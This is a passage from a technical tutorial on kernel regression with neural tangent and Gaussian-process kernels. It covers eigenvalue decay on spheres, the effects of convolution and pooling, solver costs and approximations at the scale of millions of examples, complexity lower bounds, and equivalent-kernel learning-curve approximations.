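We need the eigenfunctions to identify which components are fast. For a fully connected network with no first-layer biases and inputs distributed uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, both kernels depend only on the angle between the inputs, so K(x, x') = κ(x · x') for some function κ. This also holds if the biases start at zero and are trained. Rotating both inputs together therefore leaves the kernels unchanged.

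On a circle (d = 2), this is enough to find the eigenfunctions directly. Describe each input by its angle a, so that the kernel is an even function h(a − a'). Substituting a = u + a' and expanding the cosine gives

(1/2π) ∫ h(a − a') cos(ka) da = cos(ka') · (1/2π) ∫ h(u) cos(ku) du

The sine term from the expansion integrates to zero because h is even. So cos(ka) and sin(ka) are eigenfunctions for any even h. The architecture affects only the eigenvalue, which is a Fourier coefficient of h.

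In higher dimensions, averaging a function against the kernel and then rotating the result is the same as rotating first and averaging afterwards. A rotated eigenfunction is therefore another eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue, and the functions that share an eigenvalue form a space that rotations map to itself. The smallest such spaces are the spherical harmonics of a single degree k: polynomials of degree k on the sphere that are orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree. Degree 0 contains the constants, degree 1 the coordinates x_1, …, x_d, and degree 2 functions such as x_1x_2 and x_1² − x_2². Since no rotation turns one degree into another, the kernel rescales all harmonics of degree k by a common factor λ_k. The Funk–Hecke theorem gives this factor as a one-dimensional integral:

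λ_k = c_d ∫ κ(t) P_k(t) (1 − t²)^{(d−3)/2} dt, with t from −1 to 1

where P_k is a fixed polynomial of degree k and c_d is a normalising constant. The number of independent harmonics of degree k is

N(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · C(k + d − 3, d − 2)

for k ≥ 1, where C is the binomial coefficient. It grows like k^{d−2} for large k. In 10 dimensions there are 10 harmonics of degree 1, 54 of degree 2 and 210 of degree 3. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions there are 307,719 harmonics of degree 2, about five times the number of training images in MNIST, and over 80 million of degree 3.

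These counts limit the eigenvalues. Setting x = x' in the expansion of the kernel and averaging over the sphere gives Σ N(d, k) λ_k = κ(1), so no eigenvalue of degree k can exceed κ(1)/N(d, k), whatever the activation function or the depth. When d is large and k is small, N(d, k) is of order d^k. With a step size that doesn't grow with d, a fully connected network in the kernel regime therefore needs at least on the order of d^k steps to learn a general polynomial of degree k.

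### How fast the eigenvalues fall

For large k at fixed d, the decay of λ_k depends on how smooth the kernel is where the two inputs coincide. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved a general rule. Write t = 1 − x · x', which is half the squared distance between the inputs, and expand κ in powers of t near t = 0. If the first non-integer power is t^ν, then λ_k falls like k^{−d−2ν+1}. (A matching term at opposite inputs, x' = −x, can cancel the leading behaviour for odd or for even k.)

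With ψ the angle between the inputs, the two ingredients of the ReLU recursions from the previous section expand as

(π − ψ)/π = 1 − (√2/π) t^{1/2} + …

[sin ψ + (π − ψ) cos ψ]/π = 1 − t + (2√2/3π) t^{3/2} + …

The NNGP kernel contains only the t^{3/2} term, so ν = 3/2 and λ_k falls like k^{−d−2}. The NTK also contains the t^{1/2} term, so ν = 1/2 and λ_k falls like k^{−d}. Because t^{1/2} is proportional to the distance between the inputs, the NTK has a cone-shaped peak at x = x', while the NNGP kernel is rounded there. This sharp peak comes from the derivative of the ReLU, which jumps at zero and enters the kernel only when training changes the hidden layers. Bietti and Mairal had already found both rates for one hidden layer in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019).

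| Kernel | First non-integer power | Eigenvalue at degree k |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU NTK, any depth | t^{1/2} | k^{−d} |
| ReLU NNGP, any depth | t^{3/2} | k^{−d−2} |
| Laplace, exp(−c\|x − x'\|) | t^{1/2} | k^{−d} |
| Step-function NNGP, three hidden layers | t^{1/8} | k^{−d+3/4} |
| Squared exponential | none | faster than any power |

A smooth activation function such as tanh also gives eigenvalues that fall faster than any power of k.

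Bietti and Mairal also found that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the eigenvalue λ_k is zero for odd k ≥ 3. This is because max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2, so the network can only compute a linear function plus an even one. Basri and colleagues fitted such a network, with 2,000 hidden units, to 51 points of cos(3θ) on a circle. It passed through every point using only even frequencies, but was badly wrong between the points. Adding biases or a second hidden layer removes the problem.

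For a network with biases in which only the first layer is trained, the formula of Basri and colleagues for the circle gives an eigenvalue at frequency 1 about 109 times as large as at frequency 7. The factor of 100 in the earlier example is therefore a small gap for these kernels. Basri and colleagues also tested the prediction that training time grows with frequency k as k² on the circle and k³ on the sphere in three dimensions. They trained networks on single frequencies until the error fell to 5%. On the circle, the measured exponent was 1.94 both for one hidden layer of 4,000 units and for five hidden layers of 256 units. On the sphere, it was 2.87 for one hidden layer and 3.13 for a residual network (one with connections that skip layers) with ten hidden layers. The deep networks are far narrower than any theorem requires, so these results are good evidence that the exponents apply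 to real networks, at least for uniform data in two or three dimensions.

### Depth and the Laplace kernel

Depth does not change the exponent for ReLU networks. Adding a layer composes and multiplies the two expansions above, which keeps the powers t^{1/2} and t^{3/2} and changes only the constant in front. On MNIST, Bietti and Bach measured an accuracy of 98.49% for NTK regression with one hidden layer and 98.46% with four. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the figures were 90.65% and 90.50%.

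This result depends on the activation function. With a step function in place of the ReLU, each extra layer halves ν in the NNGP kernel, so the eigenvalues fall more slowly. The result also describes only large k. Depth does matter at low frequencies, which Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, found that deeper networks appear to learn faster. With 784 inputs, a rate of k^{−784} doesn't describe the few lowest degrees that a dataset can resolve, so the MNIST accuracies are at most weak support for the theorem. Because two kernels with the same exponent can approximate the same functions, Bietti and Bach conclude that the kernel regime is a poor setting for explaining why depth helps fully connected networks.

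The Laplace kernel, exp(−c|x − x'|), has the same pointed peak as the ReLU NTK. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) proved that on the sphere it also has the same eigenfunctions as the NTK with one hidden layer and biases, and that its eigenvalues decay at the same rate, k^{−d}. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) extended this result to deep networks. A kernel's RKHS is the space of functions with finite ‖f‖, the norm that kernel ridge regression penalises. Since ‖f‖² = Σ c_i²/λ_i for a function with coefficients c_i, two kernels with the same eigenfunctions have the same RKHS if their eigenvalues agree up to a constant factor.

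The match explains an older observation that neural networks and the Laplace kernel need similar numbers of steps to fit random labels, while a squared exponential kernel needs many more. The two kernels' predictions can still differ, because their constants differ and, off the sphere, so do their eigenfunctions. But the practical difference can be small. The Laplace kernel, which has a one-line formula and isn't derived from a network, reached 98.39% accuracy on MNIST in Bietti and Bach's test.

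### Convolution and pooling

Convolution changes the eigenfunctions' ranking much more than depth does. Xiao (2022) showed this in *Eigenspace Restructuring* for inputs made of separate patches, each uniform on its own sphere. The eigenfunctions are products of spherical harmonics, one for each patch, and each eigenvalue is of order d^{−ℓ}, where ℓ is what Xiao calls the learning index. Gradient descent takes time of order d^ℓ to learn an eigenfunction with learning index ℓ.

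Take √d patches with √d coordinates each, and a polynomial of degree h that involves two patches. The learning indices are:

| Architecture | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One convolutional layer | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Three convolutional layers, distant patches | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Three convolutional layers, nearby patches | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

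These numbers come from counting the polynomials that each architecture treats alike. A fully connected network treats all polynomials of degree h alike, and there are about d^h of them. With one convolutional layer, the relevant group contains only polynomials in two patches. There are about d pairs of patches and d^{h/2} polynomials for each pair. Further convolutional layers separate the roughly d^{3/4} pairs of nearby patches from the rest. Smaller groups can have larger eigenvalues and so be learned faster. For d = 10,000 and h = 4, the training time falls from order 10¹⁶ in a fully connected network to order 10¹¹ for nearby patches in a network with several convolutional layers.

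Xiao's result assumes filters that do not overlap and holds as d goes to infinity. *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) gives upper and lower bounds on the eigenvalues for ReLU networks with overlapping filters at fixed input size. Frequency here means how much the learned function changes between similar images, not the amount of detail within an image. In a numerical example with four pixels, the eigenvalues of a convolutional NNGP kernel fell with exponent −5.6 for functions that vary with one pixel and −11.5 for functions that vary with all four. For a fully connected kernel, the exponent was about −12 in every case.

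They also trained a convolutional network with 1,000 channels on such eigenfunctions. As the theory predicts, it learned functions of two adjacent pixels faster than functions of two pixels with a gap between them. Training time grew as the product of the frequencies raised to the power 1.3. The theoretical bounds on this exponent were 1.125 and 4, a range wide enough to make this part of the test easy to pass.

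Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions before the last layer, which makes the output insensitive to shifts of the image. It replaces each family of shifted eigenfunctions with their sum and leaves the eigenvalue unchanged. In Xiao's results, pooling reduces the data required by a factor equal to the size of the pooling window, because there are fewer functions to tell apart, but it does not shorten training when data is unlimited.

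All these advantages depend on the target function. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, shows that if this function is local, infinitely wide convolutional networks avoid the curse of dimensionality, in which the amount of data required grows rapidly with input dimension.

### Data with less symmetry

Uneven data density distorts the eigenfunctions. In their 2020 paper, Basri and colleagues solved the case of a circle with piecewise constant density p, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer in which only that layer trains. The eigenfunctions satisfy

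φ''(a) = −(p(a)/πλ) φ(a)

which is also the equation for a vibrating string of uneven weight. Where the density is constant, φ is a sine wave with frequency proportional to √p, so it oscillates twice as fast where the data are four times as dense. Learning a pure sine wave of frequency k takes a time of order k²/p*, where p* is the lowest density on the circle.

Uneven data density weakens the case for early stopping. In one demonstration, the network needed 40 epochs (passes through the training set) to fit the slowly varying part of the target in the sparse region. By then it had also fitted most of the rapidly varying part in the dense region. If the rapidly varying part had been noise, no single stopping time would have worked for both regions.

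Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, dropped the assumption about density and required only that inputs have length 1. The NTK is then a power series Σ c_p (x · x')^p with no negative coefficients, and the eigenvalues of the n-by-n kernel matrix sum to n Σ c_p. The constant term alone has an eigenvalue of n c_0, and adding the other terms cannot lower the largest eigenvalue. The effective rank, defined as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, is therefore at most Σ c_p / c_0.

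For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this bound is about 2.3 for any dataset. The largest eigenvalue makes up at least 44% of the total, and only a few others can be similarly large. The largest one is mostly a nuisance, because it reflects the constant part of the kernel but limits the step size for every other component.

Subtracting the constant term reveals more about the data. The effective rank of what remains is at most a fixed multiple of the effective rank of the matrix of inner products x_i · x_j. For the same ReLU network, that multiple is about 1.7 based on the coefficients Murray and colleagues tabulate, although their text gives 1.3. So if the inputs vary mainly along a few directions, the kernel has few large eigenvalues too. Murray and colleagues saw this in networks of width 500, where the spectrum fell steeply on photographs from the Caltech101 dataset and much more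 gradually on Gaussian noise.

These bounds hold for real data but are much less informative than the formulas for the sphere, because they limit the number of large eigenvalues but don't give the eigenfunctions. Murray and colleagues also bound the small eigenvalues for arbitrary inputs, but their condition for power-law coefficients excludes the ReLU network above, whose coefficients fall too slowly.

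Exact diagonalisation needs the data, as well as the kernel, to be symmetric. The fully connected case uses rotations that mix all the pixels, but such a rotation makes a photograph look like noise. The convolutional case uses independent rotations of each patch, but neighbouring patches of a photograph are strongly correlated. Xiao names the assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed on a product of spheres as a limitation of the theory. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) notes that most practical datasets are highly clustered, and proves that frequency bias persists on non-uniform data. Nobody has an exact formula for the eigenfunctions for a collection of photographs. The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix can be computed numerically, but this takes at least as much work as inverting the matrix, and the result applies only to one training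 set.

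## What does it cost to compute the prediction?

Computing k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹y requires evaluating the kernel on every pair of training inputs, storing the resulting matrix K, and solving a linear system with it. K is symmetric, so we evaluate only about n²/2 entries. Each entry takes 8 bytes in double precision, so storing the full matrix takes 8n² bytes.

The standard exact solver uses Cholesky factorisation instead of forming the inverse. It writes K + δI as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, in about n³/3 arithmetic operations. Solving two triangular systems then gives the weights α = (K + δI)⁻¹y in about 2n² more operations. The solver can reuse L, so each extra label vector, such as one for another class in an image dataset, adds only about 2n² operations.

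| Training examples | Kernel entries | Memory, full matrix | Cholesky operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.25 × 10⁹ | 20 GB | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 1 million | 5 × 10¹¹ | 8 TB | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 million | 1.25 × 10¹³ | 200 TB | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

One data-centre GPU performs roughly 10¹³ double-precision operations a second. At that speed, the factorisation takes 4 seconds for 50,000 examples, 9 hours for a million and 48 days for five million. Memory runs out well before a million examples, because the matrix for 100,000 already fills a GPU with 80 GB.

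### Evaluating the entries

For some kernels, evaluating the entries takes far more computation than solving the linear system. Each entry of the squared exponential kernel requires one distance and one exponential. Each entry of a convolutional kernel requires tracking covariances between positions in the two images. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first practical algorithm for computing the convolutional NTK exactly.

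Pooling greatly increases the computation these kernels require. Without it, the last layer has separate weights for each position, so the kernel depends only on the covariances between matching positions. The filter window shifts both positions by the same amount, so these covariances depend only on those between matching positions in the layer below. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 1,024 covariances per layer. Global average pooling mixes all positions before the output, so the kernel requires the covariances between every pair of positions, about a million per layer.

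Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, report the computing time for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The full squared exponential kernel takes less than one GPU minute. The Myrtle kernel, which comes from a ten-layer convolutional network with pooling, takes around 300 GPU hours but reduces the test error from around 40% to around 10%.

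Those 300 hours amount to between 0.5 and 1 millisecond per entry. Each prediction for a new image needs a new row of n entries, which takes at least half a GPU minute with 50,000 training images. For a million training images, computing the kernel matrix would take roughly 100,000 GPU hours, compared with 9 hours for the factorisation. At the standard ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, each entry takes 7⁴ = 2,401 times as much computation as at 32 by 32.

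### The tangent kernel of a finite network

Computing the empirical NTK, the kernel of an actual network, requires the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its P weights, because the infinite-width recursions don't give it. A network with O outputs has an O-by-O block of kernel values for each pair of inputs. At infinite width this block is a single number times the identity matrix, so one n-by-n matrix is enough for all the outputs, but at finite width the block is dense. For 50,000 images and ten classes, the finite-width matrix has 500,000 rows and takes 2 TB, compared with 20 GB for the infinite-width matrix.

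Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed how much computation it takes to fill in this matrix. The direct method computes all the gradients and takes their inner products, which requires on the order of n²O²P operations. With 1,000 outputs and 10 million weights, the gradients for one image contain 10¹⁰ numbers, or 40 GB in single precision, and computing the entries for one pair of images takes 10¹³ multiplications.

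They proposed two faster methods. One multiplies the block by a vector v without storing any gradients. A backward pass computes the gradient of the outputs weighted by v, and a forward pass then computes how the outputs at the other input change as the weights move in that direction. Repeating this O times gives the whole block. In a fully connected network, this saves a factor of about O.

The other method uses the structure of each layer. In a dense layer, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is an outer product of the layer's input and the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The inner product of two such matrices is the product of two vector inner products, so a layer of width W needs about 2W multiplications instead of W². The separate factor x · x' in the one-hidden-layer formula for Θ is an example of this factorisation. With this method, Novak and colleagues computed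 full 1,000-by-1,000 blocks for standard ImageNet networks, where earlier work had computed only the kernel of a single output or of the sum of the outputs.

These tests used pairs of images. For all 1.2 million images in ImageNet, the matrix would have 1.2 billion rows. It would also describe the network for only one setting of its weights, since the empirical NTK changes when the weights change.

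### Small eigenvalues and rounding

Even with enough memory and time, rounding can make the computed solution wrong. Suppose two training inputs have similarity 1 − 10⁻⁸ and labels 1 and −1. The kernel matrix has eigenvalues close to 2 and 10⁻⁸, and the labels lie along the eigenvector for the smaller eigenvalue. Single precision rounds 1 − 10⁻⁸ to 1, so the stored matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero and no solver can recover the weights from it. Double precision keeps the smaller eigenvalue to about eight digits.

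Rounding errors in the matrix and the labels can grow in the solution by a factor of up to the condition number, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Double precision has a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so a condition number of 10¹² leaves about four reliable digits in the worst case. Rounding can also turn a tiny eigenvalue negative, and Cholesky factorisation then fails because it would have to take the square root of a negative number.

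More data makes the kernel matrix more ill-conditioned. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall like i^−a, the largest eigenvalue of the n-by-n matrix grows like n and the smallest is of order n · n^−a, so their ratio, the condition number, grows like n^a. With a = 2, rounding error can exceed the smallest eigenvalue at about 4,000 examples in single precision and about 10⁸ in double precision. This estimate is crude, but *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* found that floating-point precision limits the performance of kernels beyond a critical dataset size.

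A ridge adds δ to every eigenvalue, so the condition number is at most 1 + μ_1/δ, where μ_1 is the largest eigenvalue of K. In the example with two nearly identical inputs, δ = 0.01 gives weights close to (100, −100) in either precision. But the fitted values at the two inputs are then about 10⁻⁶ and −10⁻⁶ instead of 1 and −1, because the ridge stabilizes the answer by almost entirely removing the component that made it unstable.

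### Solving by repeated multiplication

The conjugate gradient method avoids factorising the matrix. It starts from a guess for α and improves it step by step. Each step needs one product of K + δI with a vector, which takes about 2n² operations. After m steps, the method has the best approximation to the solution in the space spanned by y, (K + δI)y, …, (K + δI)ᵐ⁻¹y. In exact arithmetic it finishes within n steps, but you can stop as soon as the error is small enough.

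With condition number c, the error after m steps is at most 2((√c − 1)/(√c + 1))^m times the initial error. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes at most about 7,300 steps for c = 10⁶ and 73 steps for c = 100. For a million examples, 73 steps take 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 2,000 times fewer than Cholesky factorisation, and 7,300 steps take about 20 times fewer.

Preconditioning lowers c without changing the solution. It replaces the original system with M⁻¹(K + δI)α = M⁻¹y, where M is a matrix that resembles K + δI but is easy to invert. A common way to build M is to stop a Cholesky factorisation of K after r columns. At each step, the algorithm picks the training input whose value is most uncertain given the values at the inputs already picked. This gives a rank-r approximation R of K, and M is R + δI. If the largest eigenvalue of K − R is e, the condition number drops from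 as much as 1 + μ_1/δ to at most 1 + e/δ. The method works well when K has only a few large eigenvalues.

For simple kernels, conjugate gradients also solves the memory problem, because a computer can recompute the matrix entries at every step instead of storing them. Ke Wang and colleagues used this method in 2019 to run exact Gaussian process regression on a million points. It is impractical for the Myrtle kernel, because evaluating the entries even once takes more computation than any other part of the calculation.

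### Replacing the matrix with a smaller one

Other methods change the system instead of solving it step by step. Random features replace the kernel with an average over m random functions:

K(x, x') ≈ (1/m) Σ h_j(x) h_j(x')

When m random functions are used to approximate the kernel, regression on n training examples becomes linear regression with those functions' outputs as the m inputs. This takes about nm² operations and memory for nm numbers. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht used this method in 2007 for kernels that depend only on x − x'. For the NNGP kernel, the units in the last hidden layer of a finite network with random weights can serve as the random functions. Training only the last layer of such a network, with a ridge penalty, is therefore a random-feature approximation to NNGP regression.

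Each approximate entry has an error of order 1/√m, about 1% for m = 10,000 features. This error is harmless for the large eigenvalues but can exceed the small ones. More refined approximations exist for the NTK, but Adlam and colleagues note that they often give up accuracy for speed.

The Nyström approximation uses r of the training inputs as landmarks. It replaces K with K_nr K_rr⁻¹ K_rn, where K_nr contains the kernel values between all n inputs and the landmarks, and K_rr contains those among the landmarks. This requires about nr kernel entries and r²n operations. For 1.6 million examples and 50,000 landmarks, it needs 16 times fewer entries than the full matrix and over 300 times fewer operations than Cholesky factorisation.

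The matrix R in the preconditioner above is a Nyström approximation. Its errors there only add extra steps to the computation. When R replaces K in the regression, its errors affect the prediction, because a matrix of rank r can represent at most r components of the target.

Adlam and colleagues measured this loss for the Myrtle NTK on 1.6 million images, using four approximations: the Nyström method, the closely related subset of regressors, a block-diagonal matrix that ignores similarities between images in different blocks, and a committee of regressions fitted to separate parts of the data. All four improved as the rank or block size grew, and Nyström and subset of regressors did best. But even at a rank of 50,000, near the largest system that a standard CPU can solve, these two remained well short of conjugate gradients on the full matrix. Adlam and colleagues chose the landmarks for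 both methods at random, so a better selection might narrow the gap.

### Five million examples

To compute the full matrix, Adlam and colleagues divided its upper triangle into blocks of 5,000 by 5,000 entries. Separate machines computed the blocks on GPUs, with almost no communication between them. Five million examples required about 500,000 blocks and 100 TB on disk, half the figure in the table above because only one triangle was stored. One CPU then ran preconditioned conjugate gradients, sending pieces of each vector to many other CPUs, each of which multiplied its piece by its part of the matrix. The eigenvalues spanned such a wide range that the solver needed high precision, and the preconditioner was critical for convergence.

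Real datasets of small images are not this large, so most of the training images came from CIFAR-5m, a collection of images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The last row of the table instead uses 20 versions of each real training image, made with random crops, flips and colour changes.

| Kernel | Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2 million generated | 69.9% |
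| Convolutional, no pooling | 5 million generated | 83.4% |
| Myrtle (convolutional, with pooling) | 1.6 million generated | 89.1% |
| Tuned Myrtle | 1 million altered | 91.2% |

The kernels that needed more compute performed better at every scale relevant here and improved faster with more data. Test loss fell roughly as a power of n over four to five orders of magnitude, with a larger exponent for the convolutional kernels. A finite network with the Myrtle architecture reached 96.0% accuracy, higher than any of the kernels.

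The method was more competitive on scientific data. On a protein dataset with up to 284,000 training examples, it beat the best earlier result on three of six data splits and fell short on the other three. Every change to the architecture means recomputing the whole kernel, so the researchers tuned it on only 2,000 training examples, after checking that architecture rankings from 100 and 2,000 examples mostly agreed.

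### Theoretical limits

The cubic cost of Cholesky factorisation is not the minimum. One can invert K + δI by splitting it into four blocks, inverting two matrices of half the size, and combining the results with a fixed number of matrix multiplications. With δ > 0 the two smaller matrices always have inverses, so the procedure can repeat itself down to single numbers, and the total cost grows with the same exponent as multiplication. In the other direction, take square matrices A and B and form the block matrix

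[[I, A, 0], [0, I, B], [0, 0, I]]

Its inverse has the product AB in the top right corner, so a general method for inversion cannot have a smaller exponent than multiplication.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that OpenAI published an algorithm with this exponent in October 2026 and a proof in November that no algorithm can have a lower one. Decades of earlier work had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, independently explains the algorithm.

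For a million examples, n^(9/4) is about 3 × 10¹³, which is a ten-thousandth of the Cholesky count. But this comparison leaves out the constant factor, and Maier expects no change to practical computing. Faster inversion also doesn't reduce the n²/2 kernel evaluations. The lower bound applies to exact multiplication, and so to the exact inverse, but it doesn't rule out fast predictions, because conjugate gradients only approximates the single vector (K + δI)⁻¹y, using on the order of n² operations per step.

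Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017), in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a different lower bound that applies directly to kernel regression. For the squared exponential kernel with no ridge and all labels equal to 1, they showed that computing the sum of the weights to very high accuracy takes nearly quadratic time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH is, roughly, the hypothesis that no algorithm for logical satisfiability problems is substantially faster than trying every assignment of the variables.

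SETH is linked to kernel solvers through problems about pairs, such as finding two binary vectors among n that differ in few places. With a very short length-scale, K is close to the identity, and the sum of the entries of its inverse is roughly n minus the sum of the off-diagonal similarities. One close pair can then contribute more to this result than all the other pairs between two sets of vectors combined. A fast and accurate enough kernel solver would therefore reveal whether such a pair exists, and a fast way to find such pairs would give a satisfiability algorithm that contradicts SETH.

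In October 2026, OpenAI refuted SETH with a subexponential algorithm for satisfiability problems whose clauses have any fixed length. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also refutes SETH. The bound for kernel regression has therefore lost its support, but it may still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out for all such results in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Backurs and colleagues showed that a fast kernel solver would give a fast satisfiability algorithm. Their argument doesn't show the converse, so the new algorithms don't give a fast kernel solver. The bound also still follows if we directly assume that the problems about pairs take nearly quadratic time.

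Neither the refutation nor the old bound matters much for actual computations. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The kernel bound applies only when the relative error must be smaller than e^(−log² n), which is about 10⁻⁸³ for a million examples, while double precision is accurate only to about 10⁻¹⁶. Backurs and colleagues note that approximate solutions can be enough for good predictions, and that their result does not rule out Nyström approximations and random features on well-behaved data.

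## Why does an exact prediction formula not tell us the test error, and does averaging over datasets help?

The formula k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹y gives the prediction from one training set. To find out how well a kernel does with n typical examples, we would have to invert a different random matrix for every possible training set, square the errors and average them. Nobody can do this exactly except in special cases. Averaging still helps, because the average has a good approximation in which a single number κ, the solution of a scalar equation, replaces the inverse. The approximation requires all the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients on the eigenfunctions. It also treats the values of the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, which for most kernels they are not.

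### What a random dataset does to the symmetry

Ringel and colleagues point out that the random draw of the dataset also spoils any symmetry of the problem. The circle from the section on eigenfunctions shows how. The kernel there is h(a − a') for two angles a and a', and cos(ka) is an eigenfunction for every k. Suppose the target is cos a and there is one training input, at angle b, with no ridge. The prediction is then

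cos(b) h(a − b)/h(0)

This is a bump centred on b. It contains every frequency in h, although the target has only one. A different b gives a different mixture of frequencies.

Averaging the prediction over b cancels the other frequencies. Cosine is an eigenfunction of the kernel with eigenvalue λ_1, so the average of cos(b) h(a − b) over the circle is λ_1 cos a, and the average prediction is (λ_1/h(0)) cos a. Since h(0) is the sum of all the eigenvalues, regression on one example recovers, on average, the fraction λ_1/Σλ_i of the target.

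The cancellation happens for any number of examples. Rotating or reflecting a whole training set gives another training set that is just as probable, so the map from targets to average predictions has the full symmetry of the circle. It can therefore only rescale cos(ka). Symmetry does not give the scaling factor, which contains the average of an inverse matrix when there are two or more examples.

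### How one new example changes every prediction

The examples interact, which is why this average is difficult. After n examples, the posterior is a Gaussian process with some mean m_n(x) and covariance C_n(x, x'). It serves as the prior for the next example (x*, y*), so the formulas for regression on a single example give

m_{n+1}(x) = m_n(x) + [C_n(x, x*)/(C_n(x*, x*) + δ)] · (y* − m_n(x*))

C_{n+1}(x, x') = C_n(x, x') − C_n(x, x*) C_n(x*, x')/(C_n(x*, x*) + δ)

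The factor y* − m_n(x*) is the difference between the new label and the model's prediction before it was given that label. Adding the new example changes the prediction at each input by this difference times the posterior covariance between that input and the new one, divided by the sum of the posterior variance at the new input and the ridge.

The two-point example from the first section shows the interaction. The two training inputs have similarity 0.5 to each other, and their similarities to the test input are 0.8 and 0.3. Their labels are 1 and −1, and there is no ridge. The first example alone gives a prediction of 0.8 at the test input and 0.5 at the second training input, so the surprise at the second label is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The first example also changes the covariance between the test input and the second training input from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.8 · 0.5 = −0.1, and the variance at the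 second training input from 1 to 0.75. The second example therefore changes the test prediction by (−0.1/0.75) · (−1.5) = 0.2, which brings it to 1.0, the same value that direct inversion gave.

The two inputs are similar, yet a label far below expectation at one raised the prediction at the other. The effect of an example depends on which examples came before it, and C_n depends nonlinearly on all of them. An exact learning curve (the test error as a function of n) requires averaging the ratio in the update over the new input and all the old ones.

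### Averaging with a large ridge

The average becomes easy when the ridge is large. Write the unknown function as Σ c_i φ_i(x), as in the first section, and let Ψ be the table with entries φ_i(x_j), one row for each example and one column for each eigenfunction. The posterior covariance matrix of the coefficients is then

(Λ⁻¹ + ΨᵀΨ/δ)⁻¹

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The dataset enters only through ΨᵀΨ, and the average of ΨᵀΨ is n times the identity matrix, because the eigenfunctions are orthonormal under the data distribution. Replacing ΨᵀΨ by its average makes everything diagonal. The posterior variance of c_i becomes 1/(1/λ_i + n/δ), and regression keeps the fraction

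λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n)

of each coefficient of the target. This is the filter from the first section, and its name is the equivalent kernel approximation. Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, explain when it is accurate. The entries of ΨᵀΨ/δ fluctuate by about √n/δ from one dataset to another. If n and δ grow together, these fluctuations shrink like 1/√n while the average n/δ stays the same. For 10,000 examples and δ = 1,000, the average is 10 and the fluctuations are about 0.1. So the approximation suits many examples with very noisy labels.

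The approximation is useless without a ridge. Cohen, Malka and Ringel (*Learning curves for deep neural networks*, 2019) point out that setting the ridge δ to zero implies perfect knowledge of the target after a single example. This is a serious limitation because gradient descent on a wide network leads to kernel regression with no ridge. The approximation also ignores how the prediction varies between training sets. Ringel and colleagues give a rough condition for the approximation to hold, which is that the typical squared error must be much smaller than δ.

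### The ridge that the kernel supplies

A better approximation comes from the one-point update. Let V be the posterior variance averaged over test inputs and training sets. If the target really is a draw from the prior, V is also the average test error. A new example at x* reduces the variance at x by C_n(x, x*)²/(C_n(x*, x*) + δ). Sollich and Halees average the numerator and the denominator of this ratio separately, which turns the denominator into V + δ, and treat n as a continuous variable. They call both steps "rather drastic". The resulting differential equation has the solution

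V = Σ 1/(1/λ_i + n/(δ + V))

This is the equivalent kernel result with δ + V in place of δ, so the variation that regression has not yet explained acts like extra label noise. V appears on both sides, so we have to solve for it, but it is only one number.

It is convenient to define κ = (δ + V)/n. (This κ has nothing to do with the function κ(x · x') that described kernels on the sphere.) Substituting it into the equation for V gives

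n = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ

The right-hand side falls steadily as κ grows, so there is at most one solution, and a computer finds it immediately. On average, regression recovers a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of the target's i-th coefficient. This fraction is 50% when λ_i = κ, 91% when λ_i = 10κ, and 9% when λ_i = κ/10, so κ is a soft threshold between the eigenfunctions that regression has learned and those it hasn't.

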